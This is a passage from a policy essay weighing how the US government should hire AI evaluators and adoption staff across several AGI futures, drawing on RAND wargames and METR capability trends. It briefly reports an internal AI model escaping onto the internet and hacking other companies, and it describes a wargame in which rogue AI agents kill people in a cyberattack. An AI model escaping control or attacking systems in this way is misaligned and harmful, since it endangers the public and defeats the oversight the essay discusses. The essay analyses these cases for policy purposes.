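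Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) described four runs of another scenario in a second *Infinite Potential* report. A huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was, so they asked for a way to analyze AI models quickly and trace an attack to its source. They were unsure whether the government should build this ability itself or rely on AI companies, where most of the experts work.

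These exercises are good evidence of what informed people ask for under pressure, but only 17 of the 50 players in the cyberattack scenario were current or former officials. In one session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The organizers also set out to record which capabilities players wished they had, so the exercises were almost certain to produce a list of them. Of the seven main capabilities listed, only rapid analysis depends mainly on AI specialists. The others include backup systems, secure communications and a private channel to China.

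No published run has compared groups with and without technical advisers. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might let players analyze and trace the attack. If their decisions improved, that would be better evidence for hiring technical staff than the exercises have produced so far.

### Staff who use AI and staff who test it

AI talent includes both adoption staff, who help agencies such as the IRS use AI by building tools, preparing data and training colleagues, and evaluators, who test new models for dangerous abilities such as designing a virus. A government could have plenty of one and hardly any of the other. Most Tech Force projects are adoption work, and CAISI does most of the civilian testing.

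Mitre told the Senate that, judging by military history, adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it first. If that holds for AGI, adoption staff could affect national power more than evaluators do. Adoption staff also find problems that laboratory tests miss, because they see models fail at real work.

The two jobs need separate managers. A team that has spent a year introducing an AI system has an interest in saying that it works, and an evaluator who reports to that team's head will find it hard to disagree. Agencies should also count the two groups separately, since the official totals from the 2023–24 hiring surge did not distinguish between them.

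### Hiring speed and AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

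At that rate, models improve a great deal while the government hires someone:

| Period | Days | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPM's hiring target | 80 | 0.7 | 1.7 times |
| Average federal hire | 101 | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| Average Top Secret clearance for a contractor | 243 | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| Tech Force, from launch to 500 engineers at work | 337 | 3.1 | 8.4 times |
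| Two-year term | 730 | 6.7 | About 100 times |

If the trend held for two years, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Meeting OPM's hiring target would save three weeks, or about a fifth of a doubling. That is useful, but an engineer on a two-year term would see more than six doublings after she starts, so it matters much more that she can keep learning, with access to new models and time to experiment with them. An agency should also hire her for her ability to design good tests, since her knowledge of today's models will soon be out of date.

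The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons would still double between six and seven and a half times in two years. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

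A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If that gap stayed constant, models' performance on real work would be about a year and a half behind their performance on the tests, at METR's pace. But Naam found that the gap was growing, which means that models are also improving more slowly at real work. An engineer's knowledge would then stay useful for longer than the table suggests.

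### AGI within two years

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, according to IFP. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes a METR assessment that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He thinks AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year.

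Suppose AGI arrives in December 2028. Evaluators would check companies' claims to have built it, tell the President what it can do and estimate how soon rivals will catch up. An engineer who applies now and waits the average 101 days will start in mid-March 2027, about 21 months before AGI arrives. If she needs a Top Secret clearance first, she may not start until the end of September. Most scholarship students just starting their degrees would arrive too late. Much of the work would therefore fall to people already in government, and moving a good evaluator from a less urgent project could help more than advertising a new job.

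None of these people could do much without access to companies' internal models. An evaluator who sees only public models might learn about AGI months after it exists. METR had internal data for its assessment, but the published version was heavily redacted. IFP points out that California's and New York's AI laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models got onto the internet and hacked other companies.

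### Slow progress

AGI may also take much longer. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reviewed forecasts and technical constraints and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. If it arrives near the end of that period, scholarships and permanent careers have time to produce results, and even a digital service academy could be useful.

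Adoption staff would have the most to do. They would replace old computer systems, judge suppliers' claims and show agencies how to use existing models. Evaluators would still need to test each new generation of models, but the government might need fewer of them. The start date would matter less than whether people stayed long enough to learn how their agency works.

The main danger is that agencies would hire people for an emergency that doesn't come and have no other work for them. Winter and Bullock's admission about redundant policies applies mainly to people who can only do AGI work. An engineer who can also fix a benefits system would still be worth her salary if AI progress stopped.

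### A government-led project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that proposal and a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

A project of this kind would probably recruit most of its researchers from AI companies. Existing government staff would be more useful protecting the models, overseeing contractors and testing the results independently of the people who produced them. They would need clearances before the project began, because much of the work would be secret from the start. Winter and Bullock do not endorse a crash program, but they argue that one would go better if the government already had qualified people.

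Secrecy could also make these staff useless. A project director who disliked outside scrutiny could deny evaluators access to the relevant compartment or control their promotions. The evaluators would need a way to report to someone outside the project, and enough computing power to run tests without asking the builders.

### Company-led development

Companies now lead AI development, and Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, considers it most likely that they will continue to, with limited government involvement. In that case, the government would need people who can test a model before its release, work out what safeguards it needs and explain the results to officials. The staff IFP wants CAISI to place inside companies could also learn about major research projects and unreleased models.

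Evaluators have to be in place before a company finishes its model, because a warning that comes after release may be too late. They also need a right to see the model, but CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary information-sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose by being open. A team of 184 people without access to unreleased models could easily learn less than a team of 20 with access.

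How much technical staff can help also depends on their authority inside government. Marsh warns against putting scarce specialists into narrow jobs under managers who know little about AI. A test result has no effect if the manager who receives it doesn't understand it and has no one to pass it to.

### A sudden crisis

Even the faster hiring routes usually take months, so the government would need to have the specialists in RAND's cyberattack scenario employed, or cleared and on call, before the first report arrived. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise says that governments must develop crisis tools and plans long before they need them.

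The specialists would try to establish whether an AI had caused the damage, who controlled it and how to stop it. But much of the evidence would be on private networks, and Smith and colleagues note that the government would depend on the networks' owners for it. Even if the government identified a rogue AI, it might be unable to contain it unless someone had the authority and technical means to shut systems down.

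AI specialists might not be the most important people in some crises. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. An AI evaluator could help work out which model had designed the virus, but doctors and epidemiologists would have to detect it first.

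### AI agents doing most technical work

IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If AI agents also wrote most government software, agencies would need far fewer programmers. The remaining staff would decide what to build, check the agents' work and take responsibility for the results.

Models are still weak at some of this work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is, for now, a good reason to employ people who can design tests. That reason may not last, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

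Agencies should have these supervisors in place while people can still check much of the agents' work by hand. An engineer who has compared hundreds of an agent's answers with her own will know better which answers to trust. She could do little without a budget for the computing needed to run many agents. She would also be a poor check on a supplier if she could test its agents only with other agents from the same company.

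### What else the money could buy

Well-supported staff would be of some use in all six futures, but they may not be the best use of the money. With $10 million a year, an agency could hire about 22 technical staff at IFP's estimated cost per CAISI employee. It could instead pay outside evaluators, or spend the money on disease surveillance and backup systems.

The scores in this table are invented, purely to illustrate the reasoning. Each is the net benefit over the next few years, where zero means that the money only broke even:

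| Future (illustrative scores) | Own staff | Outside evaluators | Surveillance and backups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI within two years | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Slow progress | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Government-led project | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Company-led development | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Sudden crisis | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| AI agents doing most technical work | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Hiring scores positively in every row but highest in only three. Outside evaluators score highest if AGI is two years away, assuming a contract with an existing team would produce results sooner. Surveillance and backups score highest in a crisis because they limit the damage whatever the cause. They also score highest if agents take over much of the work the agency's staff would have done.

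If all six futures count equally, hiring has the highest average score by a narrow margin, but small changes can reverse that. If the crisis gets more than about 21 percent of the weight and the other five futures share the rest equally, surveillance and backups score higher. If companies deny the staff access to their models, hiring's score in the company-led future falls from 6 to 1 and its average falls to 3.3. Legal access to unreleased models might therefore add more value than many extra employees, and it would cost the government very little.

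The futures also overlap, since a crisis could easily happen while companies lead development. The agency could also split the $10 million between staff and the other options. This would likely do better than spending it all on staff, because the first few experts would probably be worth much more than the twentieth.

### Arrival and survival

Critics can reasonably object that the government will build technical capacity too late. This objection is strong against a new academy but weaker against hiring experienced people, who could still have 21 months to work even if AGI comes in two years. If AGI is closer than that, the government should concentrate on giving its current staff access and authority.

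A future administration can also dismantle whatever this one builds, and the 2025 cuts showed how vulnerable recent recruits are. Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, though not much harder to defund. Spreading experts among several agencies, Congress and outside organizations would reduce the damage from any one cut.

### Power in the wrong hands

Technical staff might help a government do harm. An administration could use them to monitor its critics, favor friendly companies or take control of the most powerful models. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to have abused emergency powers to punish the company for a lawful negotiating position.

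They reply that skill at safety testing helps a government protect people much more than it helps a government threaten them. They would also require officials to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Marsh accepts that adding talent could do more harm than good, but considers the risk minor. He thinks the United States is still fairly resistant to a coup and that much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret.

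The reply works better for evaluators than for adoption staff, because testing whether a model can make a weapon gives the President little new power over citizens, while automating surveillance could give the President a great deal. Evaluators can still come under political pressure, as when the White House removed CAISI's director after four days. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the essay, added that expert agencies are harder to build now that the Supreme Court has ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the President.

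The joint congressional committee on AGI that Marsh proposes would help here. Its expert staff would give members of Congress advisers whom the President could not dismiss, and the committee could demand documents and testimony from AI companies.

### Racing with China

Better expertise might also speed up a race to AGI. In RAND's China scenario, players who believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Experts who confirmed that a company was close to AGI could push officials toward such a response.

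Evaluators could also show that a claim was exaggerated or that the advantage would not last. Frelinger and Mueller think belief in an overwhelming and enduring advantage drives countries into an all-out race. Evaluators who can test that belief might therefore slow the race, while adoption staff who help the armed forces use AI better seem more likely to intensify it. RAND's exercises cannot show which effect is larger because RAND has not yet varied how much expertise the players have.

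### Buying the expertise instead

The government could avoid its own hiring rules by paying METR and similar groups, which already employ good evaluators. This may well be quicker and better for a single test. IFP wants CAISI to both organize a group of outside evaluators and hire more staff.

But outside groups need companies' permission to see internal models, can't combine their results with secret intelligence without clearances, and can't make a company act on what they find. Winter and Bullock examined two prominent proposals for private regulation of AI, one by Dean Ball and one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Both depend on a competent government office to supervise the private regulators. As with other contractors, an agency still needs a few employees who can judge the work and are senior enough to be heard when a result is alarming.
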